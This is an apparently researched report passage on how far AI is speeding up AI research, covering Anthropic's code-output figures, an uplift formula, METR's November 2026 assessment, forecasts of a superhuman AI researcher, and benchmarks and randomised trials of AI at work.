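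That last jump is surprisingly large. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, puts output at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. A rise from 2.5 to 8 in two quarters is about 1.8-fold growth per quarter, and another quarter at that rate would have brought the figure to about 14. Engineers may have started running many more agents simultaneously. Globaia, which charts AI trends, reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. The filing may also count code differently from the June article.

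Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025, more than 80% in May 2026 and over 90% in September. If total output was 45 times the 2024 amount and Claude wrote exactly 90% of it, people would still be writing 4.5 times as much code by hand as they did in 2024. That is hard to believe at a company where one employee reported writing no code for about five months. Either Claude's share was nearer 98%, or Anthropic counts some code as written by people who didn't type it.

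Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. AI often uses more lines than a person would for the same function, and it rewrites code freely. If an agent writes 1,000 lines on Monday and replaces them all on Tuesday, the engineer has merged 2,000 lines, but the program contains only 1,000.

The value of the extra code is harder to judge. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so the fixes were worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's usual work.

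Anthropic expects human review to slow down AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and Claude now reviews proposed changes before engineers merge them. In Anthropic's test of this reviewer on old changes, Claude caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. A company that relies on such a reviewer can merge far more code than its staff could read, but may not discover the mistakes the reviewer missed until later.

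Public counts have similar weaknesses. In a study of how people use its coding agent, Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. This shows that agents are spreading, but a project counts the same whether an agent changed one line or wrote everything. Counting commits, the sets of changes that programmers save, can exaggerate how much agents do, because an agent can split one job into dozens of commits. New app releases are closer to finished products, but an app that nobody opens adds as much to the total as a popular one, and AI lets many hobbyists publish apps for the first time. None of these counts includes the private code that AI companies use for research.

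### From lines of code to researcher uplift

In a July 2026 note, Kwa tried to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff were getting done, given that they were producing eight times as much code. The note is his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

He treats research as a combination of code and everything else a researcher produces, such as ideas and interpretations of results. He assumes that AI speeds up only the coding and that researchers divide their time in whatever way gets the most research done. Their uplift, U, is then

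U = [b × g^(s−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(s−1)).

Here b is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and g is how many times faster AI makes coding. The elasticity of substitution, s, describes how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. At s = 0, more of either is useless without more of the other, while at high values one can easily replace the other.

At s = 1 the formula's exponent would divide by zero, but as s approaches 1 the result approaches g^b. If researchers used to spend a quarter of their time coding and AI makes coding eight times as fast, their uplift is 8^0.25, or about 1.7. Kwa instead sets b at 0.5, roughly the median answer from people he asked, and gets 8^0.5, or 2.83. The result therefore depends heavily on how much time researchers used to spend coding, and Kwa says he is very unsure about that.

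Anthropic reported how much code its staff produced, which isn't the same as how fast they produced it. If s is below 1, researchers who suddenly have plenty of code will spend more of their day on other work. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must be coding much more than eight times as fast. Kwa derives the link between total code output, M, and coding speed:

M = g^s ÷ U^(s−1).

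The table uses his equations with b = 0.5. Its last column applies them to the third-quarter figure, which came out after his note.

| Ease of substitution (s) | Coding speed-up if output is 8 times higher | Uplift if output is 8 times higher | Uplift if output is 45 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.91 | 12.2 |

When code output rises eightfold, the estimated uplift is nearly the same however easily code substitutes for other work, which is measured by s. Kwa calls this a mathematical coincidence. It holds best when output has risen about 7.4-fold and no longer holds at 45-fold, where the same method gives an uplift anywhere from under 4 to over 12, depending on s. Anthropic could narrow this range by asking its researchers how they spend their time, because they should now spend about 4% of it on code if s is 0.5 and about 96%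 if s is 2.

Kwa then considers why his estimate might be too high. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and allowing for that lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also make code longer. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the trial's estimate is based on only ten people and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's line count is inflated by the same factor, the eightfold increase is really 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2.

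Researchers may also be writing code they barely need, and may write more of it because working with agents is fun. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. After weighing all this, he thinks uplift from coding agents alone was probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

Anthropic's staff gave higher estimates. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research employees, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), reviewing the company's February risk report, had already found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of making such estimates.

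The meaning of "four times" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test. The company should value its AI as much as it would value having no AI but staff who get four hours of work done in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. By that standard, a fourfold uplift seemed very unlikely at the time.

### How much of the research Claude leads

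Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research and development Claude does, without relying on counts of lines of code. According to Globaia, Anthropic split model development into 378 kinds of task, such as designing an experiment or repairing a broken training run. Each month it rated them on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Claude "leads" a task if it takes a high-level request and does most of the work, and a person then approves the result.

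By this measure, Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026, 12% in May and 26% in August. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August, but none of it was fully automated.

Claude produced these ratings itself, and Anthropic checked them against ratings by staff. Claude's rating matched the staff rating exactly 59% of the time and was within one level of it 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time. This can happen if individual raters are erratic and Claude tends to choose the level most of them would. The check makes gross errors unlikely, but it can't reveal a bias that Claude and the staff share, such as overlooking the time people spend repairing Claude's work. The frequent disagreement among staff also suggests that the categories are vague.

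The rise from March to August is more informative than the level, since a constant bias couldn't produce a rise by itself. But 26% is a share of the work and doesn't translate directly into speed. Even if the tasks Claude led took no human time, people doing the other 74% at their old pace would finish only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger gain has to come from the tasks that people and Claude work on together.

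AI helps least with decisions. Epoch AI mapped 62 tasks at leading AI companies and judged that AI typically takes the lead in writing and reviewing code and in launching training runs. People still choose what to work on, what to release and how to allocate compute.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude is improving at smaller decisions. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, and asked various models what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the investigation ended, compared each model's choice with the researcher's. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers in general.

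### METR's estimate of the pace of progress

None of these figures measures how fast the models are improving. METR tried to measure this from inside Anthropic and published its results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work for 11 weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on staffing, AI use, training compute and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it.

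The main public evidence uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale behind the AI Futures Project's revenue forecasts. It combines more than 50 benchmarks, so it can still separate models after some of those benchmarks are saturated. Epoch AI estimates how difficult each benchmark is from the models that took several of them, then how capable each model must be to get the scores it did. Exam boards use the same method, called item response theory, to compare pupils who sat different papers. In a simple version,

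expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (capability − difficulty))),

where k sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models mean anything.

Anthropic adapted the index for internal use and added many of its own benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation, the internal scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. On the internal version, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR puts the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

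The ratio depends on how METR does the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The lower figure of 1.4 could be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has since been catching up, but it could be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

Saturation also makes the recent pace hard to measure. With k set at 0.1 for illustration, a model 20 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%. A year at the old pace would raise that to 97%, and a year at the new, doubled pace would raise it to just over 99%. Researchers would have to distinguish the two paces by a difference of about two percentage points.

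METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident the cause is not faster growth in training compute. AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life".

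Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR disclosed that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's coming share sale gave it a motive to exaggerate, but its earlier public statements understated the speed-up from AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated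 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's estimate is therefore decent evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, since METR had unusual access and little reason to exaggerate. It is much weaker evidence for the 80% figure, because METR's reasons for that number are redacted.

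### Why 45 times the code gives about twice the progress

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why research speeds up much less than the people doing it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, and Cotra's rough estimate is 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

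Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so making them twice as fast doesn't double the rate at which they find better methods. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose model both Kwa and Cotra's critics use, assumes that

pace of better methods = (researchers' labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45.

With compute unchanged, a fivefold uplift gives 5^0.55, or 2.4 times the pace.

These steps can connect Anthropic's code count to METR's estimate. The table below starts from 45 times as much code, uses the 1.83-fold figure from METR's early trial to remove extra length, and sets s at 1. It then assumes that training compute accounts for between a third and a half of all progress and is still growing at its old rate.

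| | Half of time once spent coding | A quarter of time once spent coding |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 45 | 45 |
| Allowing for longer code | 25 | 25 |
| Researcher uplift | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Pace of better methods | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Pace of overall progress | 1.7 to 1.9 | 1.3 to 1.4 |

So 45-fold code and roughly twofold progress can both be true. A forecaster who hears "45 times the code" should expect research to be between a third faster and twice as fast. The agreement in the middle column doesn't confirm METR's estimate, because several inputs are guesses and the last column fits the code count just as well.

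Cotra runs the calculation in the other direction. If AI is making better methods arrive two to three times as fast, and labour and experiment compute matter equally, researcher uplift must be the square of that, or four to nine. Cotra then allows for diminishing returns. In the past, growth in staff and compute made up for ideas getting harder to find. At a doubled pace, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so uplift has to keep rising to hold the new pace. With this allowance, Cotra estimates an uplift of perhaps ten today.

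Staff at Anthropic informally report an uplift of about twelve. Such reports have been unreliable, so the match is less impressive than it looks. But the staff estimates have moved in the same direction as the code count, which was 5.8 times the old level when staff reported an uplift of four.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

The estimate covers one company over one year, and a few models strongly influence the slope. A steady 15 points a year plus a single 14-point jump would also produce a 29-point rise in that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could support this reading, with the jump at Mythos Preview, but he thinks the unreleased models rule it out. Including those models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but outsiders can't test them.

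Mythos Preview may also have been an unusual model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it belonged to a new, larger tier of Anthropic's models. If so, progress could return to a slower pace in later models as compute goes back to its trend. It adds that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks. METR is confident that training compute isn't responsible, which counts against the explanation based on model size but not the one based on benchmarks.

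The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more awkward objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a comment thread that began in 2024). On the public index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up only once, whereas the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as at first if reasoning and coding agents had each caused a separate doubling. Anthropic may simply have made the same advance later.

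Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on the index rose by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. METR's own statement that other factors mattered in late 2025 also fits this objection. Cotra replies that reasoning models might have started the faster pace, while AI's help with research now keeps progress from slowing again. The evidence for this is redacted, so nostalgebraist's explanation remains a serious one for everybody outside Anthropic and METR.

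Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but attributes less of it to AI. When AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so the company has good reason to give them more compute. Suppose uplift is fourfold and Anthropic also quadruples the compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, the faster labour multiplies the pace by 4^0.55, or 2.1, and the extra compute multiplies it by 4^0.45, or 1.9. Labour then accounts for 55% of the combined effect (measured in logarithms), and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

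METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute used in experiments may still have grown faster. Compute growing at its old rate can't explain an acceleration, so the explanation depends on extra growth, which Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives. How much of the effect to credit to AI is also partly a matter of definition. If AI is the reason the extra compute was worth buying, one could fairly credit AI with the whole effect. Separating AI's contribution from that of compute matters more for forecasts, because an acceleration that needs ever more compute will fade if Anthropic can't keep buying it.

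Staff growth raises a similar problem. Anthropic has been hiring rapidly, but it also did so in the earlier period, and if more researchers shared the same compute, research output would grow more slowly than headcount.

### What forecasters made of the estimate

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project used it to revise its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Simple arithmetic gives about the same number. The measured pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and adding 80% of that to 1 gives 1.72. A pace of exactly 2 would give 1.8.

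In August, even the most bullish settings of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. They now mainly forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They used several methods to estimate when it will arrive.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
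|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's ratings of how much work Claude leads | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All six forecasters now expect this AI in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The six forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

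Most of the simple methods extend a trend without letting AI speed up its own improvement, so their dates could be too late. The full model includes that feedback, which is one reason its date is the earliest. When the forecasters also required the model to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, its date moved later because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those runs.

Filtering a model in this way treats METR's estimate as correct. But a result that was very unlikely under the model is also a reason to suspect the measurement. Suppose a forecaster takes the 4% literally and thinks METR would report a doubling with 60% probability if the speed-up were really that large and 10% if it were smaller (both figures are invented). METR's report would then raise the chance of a large speed-up from 4% to 20%, still far from certainty. Someone who already expected a large speed-up, as Mowshowitz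 did, should end up with a much higher probability.

Cotra's extrapolation is the most dramatic. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner, the acceleration compounds. Cotra calculates that this would bring superintelligence within a year, but describes the calculation as naive. It depends on the speedup from AI growing faster than ideas get harder to find.

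In a July analysis of the economics of AI improving itself, METR (2026) listed ways the resulting acceleration could die down. Researchers could run short of data or of compute for training and experiments, or AI could get better at research without improving much at anything else. METR did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and it could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In the November assessment, it again saw no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times while working on the assessment.

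The past year fits a one-time jump in the pace of progress about as well as it fits a self-reinforcing loop, but the two lead to very different forecasts. If today's pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate. With a loop, the AI Futures Project's model puts that figure at four to five years. Globaia reports that writers at Scheme would expect superintelligence around 2030 if the real speed-up is only a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 and one large training run produced the rest of the apparent gain.

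The newest public result is evidence of a faster pace. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 161 in August 2026 to 174 in November, with Claude Fable 5.2. At the old rate of 15 points a year, that rise would have taken over ten months. However, a single release is weak evidence of a trend, and Epoch AI recalculates the index whenever it adds models, which can move earlier scores by a few points. If Anthropic's models keep gaining about 29 points a year through 2027, a one-time change in pace will look more likely. A rise to 40 or 50 points a year would be evidence for the loop, especially if other companies' models also sped up and researchers had new benchmarks hard enough to measure the gains.

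## Benchmarks, task tests and trials compared with company data

Researchers can give AI a task and check the result, which avoids many of the problems with company figures, such as waiting for a firm to buy the software or guessing why its sales rose. METR measures the tasks AI can do by how long they take people. OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety, a research group, have people grade AI's attempts at paid work. Randomised trials measure how much faster people work with AI.

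### How METR fits a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes successfully half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

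The version of the test that METR used until late 2026 has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours average to two hours. Where nobody succeeded or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the time. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the passes and failures:

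probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's actual results most likely. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. If β were 0.6 (an illustrative value), its 80% horizon would be about 1.2 hours. People could therefore describe the same results as showing that the model handles tasks of one and a half working days or tasks of about an hour, depending on which success rate they use.

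A success rate of 50% is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why the best models outgrew the tasks

METR can pin down a model's time horizon only if the model fails enough of the long tasks, and none of METR's 230 tasks takes more than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so the tasks set only a loose upper limit on its estimated horizon. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

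Near the top of the range, the result also depends on how the analyst fits the curve. In a March analysis, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

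The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of the task's true length. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

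The rate of growth is much more reliable. ErnestScribbler's doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that inflates all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. But some doublings may be easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Anyone who extends the trend in a straight line assumes that each doubling takes about the same amount of progress.

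In November 2026, METR published a new version of its task set, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

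The models did much worse at tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding and maths problems because a computer can check the answers, but it may take a year to find out whether a research idea was good.

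### Tests on paid work

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test AI on ordinary professional work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and each task requires producing something such as a document, spreadsheet or presentation. An expert in the field reads the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a professional (see the reference page *Epoch AI*). The model's score is usually the percentage of tasks on which it wins or draws.

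In the first results, which covered 220 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 won or drew 47% of the time and GPT-5 38.8%, according to CoinGeek. OpenAI built the test, so it is reassuring that a rival's model came first. By December the best score had reached 70.9%, a figure Arora (2025) examines in detail in *GDPVAL*. Some tables count only wins and others count wins and draws, so forecasters can mistake a change of measure for progress.

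A newer version, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, compares models with each other and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the top three are nearly tied. The ratings don't show how the models compare with professionals.

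The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole freelance projects, including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, as Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good, by the standard of what a paying client would accept. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of work. The average project takes about 25 hours and is worth $600, based on the total value of $144,000 that the news site The Decoder reports.

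When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects, or six. In July 2026, the best score was 16.1%, or about 39 projects, according to *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026). Claude Fable 5 achieved it, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. These results predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If the projects were a random sample of freelance work, the margin of error on the 16.1% would be about five percentage points either way, but the rise from 2.5% is far too large to be due to chance.

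In late 2025, AI matched or beat professionals on most tasks in GDPval but failed at nearly everything in the Remote Labor Index, another test of paid work. The results differ mostly because the work differs. GDPval gives the model a clear request, the files it needs and one attempt, as The Decoder notes. A Remote Labor Index project may require a video or three-dimensional model whose parts all fit together, and one bad part can make the whole project unacceptable. Forecasters can therefore support very different views of AI at work depending on which test they quote.

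### METR's trials with software developers

A randomised trial can isolate AI's effect on people's real work. METR ran its first one with developers from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from the to-do lists of open-source projects they knew well, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task, so hard tasks were about as likely to fall into one group as the other.

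Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to about 40% longer. They thought AI had sped them up, according to Bowley (2026) in *METR's developer productivity research*. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser in JavaScript. People who know a program well have less to gain from an assistant that is new to it, so the slowdown was always a poor guide to how AI affected beginners. Hardly anyone would choose the same AI tools today, but the result still shows that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

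METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that the data gave an unreliable signal and that it would change the trial's design. More and more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Others took part but withheld some tasks they wanted to use AI for.

A trial can understate the benefit of AI if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for 50 tasks and makes no difference to another 50 of equal length, for an average saving of 25%. If developers hold back 40 of the first group, AI speeds up only 10 of the 60 tasks left in the trial, and the measured saving is about 8%.

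METR's estimates from the larger trial were small and uncertain. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Bowley warns against social media posts that cited the first estimate as proof of an 18% productivity gain. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes the passage.

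Later analysis hasn't removed this problem. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) found an overall speed-up of 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the context. A calculation deliberately biased towards high values gave 20%. Reweighting a trial's tasks can correct for having too few of some kind, but it can't show what happened on tasks that developers never submitted.

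Many developers refuse to work without AI, which is evidence that they value it. It is weaker evidence that AI makes them faster, because developers in the first trial mistakenly thought it did. METR could avoid the refusals by randomly assigning developers to an older or a newer model, so that everyone had some AI. This trial would measure how much the better model helps, which is closer to what forecasters want to know.

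### From passing a test to usable work

Most test tasks are tidier than real jobs. METR's original tasks come with full instructions and an automatic check, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. METR suggests treating a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or outside contractor two hours, since someone who already knows the project may need much less time. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI that improves on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to become more useful in practice, but think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do a whole profession.

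Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the kind of work that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. One small research organisation is a narrow sample of employers, but its tasks can't have been chosen to suit an automatic grader.

The gap may be large at the AI companies themselves. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's use in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. These ratios compare different kinds of task, and the extrapolated horizons are estimates rather than METR measurements, but the ratios are still reason for caution in applying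 METR's figures to ordinary work. If real-work horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put them about 18 months behind. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown more slowly than the extrapolated ones; if so, the delay is growing.

Another weakness is leakage, which lets a model score well by remembering test questions or answers from its training data. About 15% of METR's earlier tasks were public. Without them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7, while other models' results usually changed by only 5% to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop came from a handful of public machine-learning tasks of a type at which Opus 4.6 was unusually good.

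Scores also depend on the scaffold, the set-up around the model that gives it tools and manages its steps. According to the announcement of the July results for the Remote Labor Index, reposted by HumanProgress, the newer models ran with stronger scaffolding, so the scaffold may account for some of the rise to 16.1%. This matters a great deal for estimating how fast the models are improving, but hardly affects forecasts of what businesses will be able to do, provided they can use the same scaffold.

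Benchmarks other than METR's tasks are also saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. Even a far better model could gain at most two points on that FrontierMath tier.

### The signals side by side

The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. "Attribution" means separating AI's effect from everything else that could have moved the figure.

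| Signal | What it measures | Delay after capability changes | Ease of manipulation | Difficulty of attribution | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and time horizons | Success at set tasks, usually with checkable answers | Days to weeks | Medium; developers can train for the test | Low | Anyone, for public tasks; the testers, for private ones |
| Tests on paid work | Quality compared with a professional's work | Weeks to months | Medium | Low | Mostly the testers |
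| Randomised trials | Time that people save | Months to a year or more | Low, though participants can select themselves | Low if few people or tasks drop out | The researchers, and others if they share the data |
| Announced job cuts | Planned cuts and the stated reason | Unpredictable; can come before AI does the work | High | High | Outsiders can check some layoffs but rarely the reason |
| Executive surveys | Managers' estimates of AI's effect | Months to years | Low to medium | High | The researchers, in part, against later results |
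| Payroll records | How many people firms employ | Months to years | Low | High | Researchers with access to the records |
| AI companies' revenue | What customers pay | Weeks to months after release | Low in audited accounts, higher for run rates | Medium to high | Auditors and investors |
| Research spending | Money going into research | Often precedes new models, but lags automation | Medium; accounting choices matter | High | Auditors, for totals; the company, for how it splits them |
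| Code counts | Code that staff and AI produce | Days to weeks | High | Medium | The company |

The figures that are easiest to attribute to AI come from artificial conditions, while it is hard to tell how much AI contributed to figures from real businesses. A good randomised trial would avoid both problems, but METR's experience suggests that trials are getting harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

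Outside checks have already changed how forecasters should use the time horizon. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so Fithian and ErnestScribbler could recalculate its results. Outsiders can't do the same with Anthropic's code counts or with most of the evidence behind METR's assessment of the company.

A test of AI can support an employer's claim that AI replaced workers only if it covers the jobs that the employer cut. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* presents the Remote Labor Index alongside the more than 100,000 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, but combining the two doesn't necessarily make either stronger evidence. The index covers freelance projects such as animation and architectural drawing, so it can't confirm that AI took over the work of, say, a payments company's dismissed managers.

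### High test scores and no effect at firms

The best GDPval score was 70.9% in December 2025. That same winter, about nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. We can be quite confident that both results are roughly right, even though they look contradictory.

Suppose a task takes an employee 60 minutes by hand. With AI, the employee spends 20 minutes explaining the task and checking the result. If the result is good enough, they are finished. If not, they do the task themselves, which takes the usual 60 minutes. The average time is then

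20 + (1 − success rate) × 60 minutes.

| Success rate | Average time with AI | Change from 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 16.1% | 70 minutes | 17% longer |
| 33.3% | 60 minutes | none |
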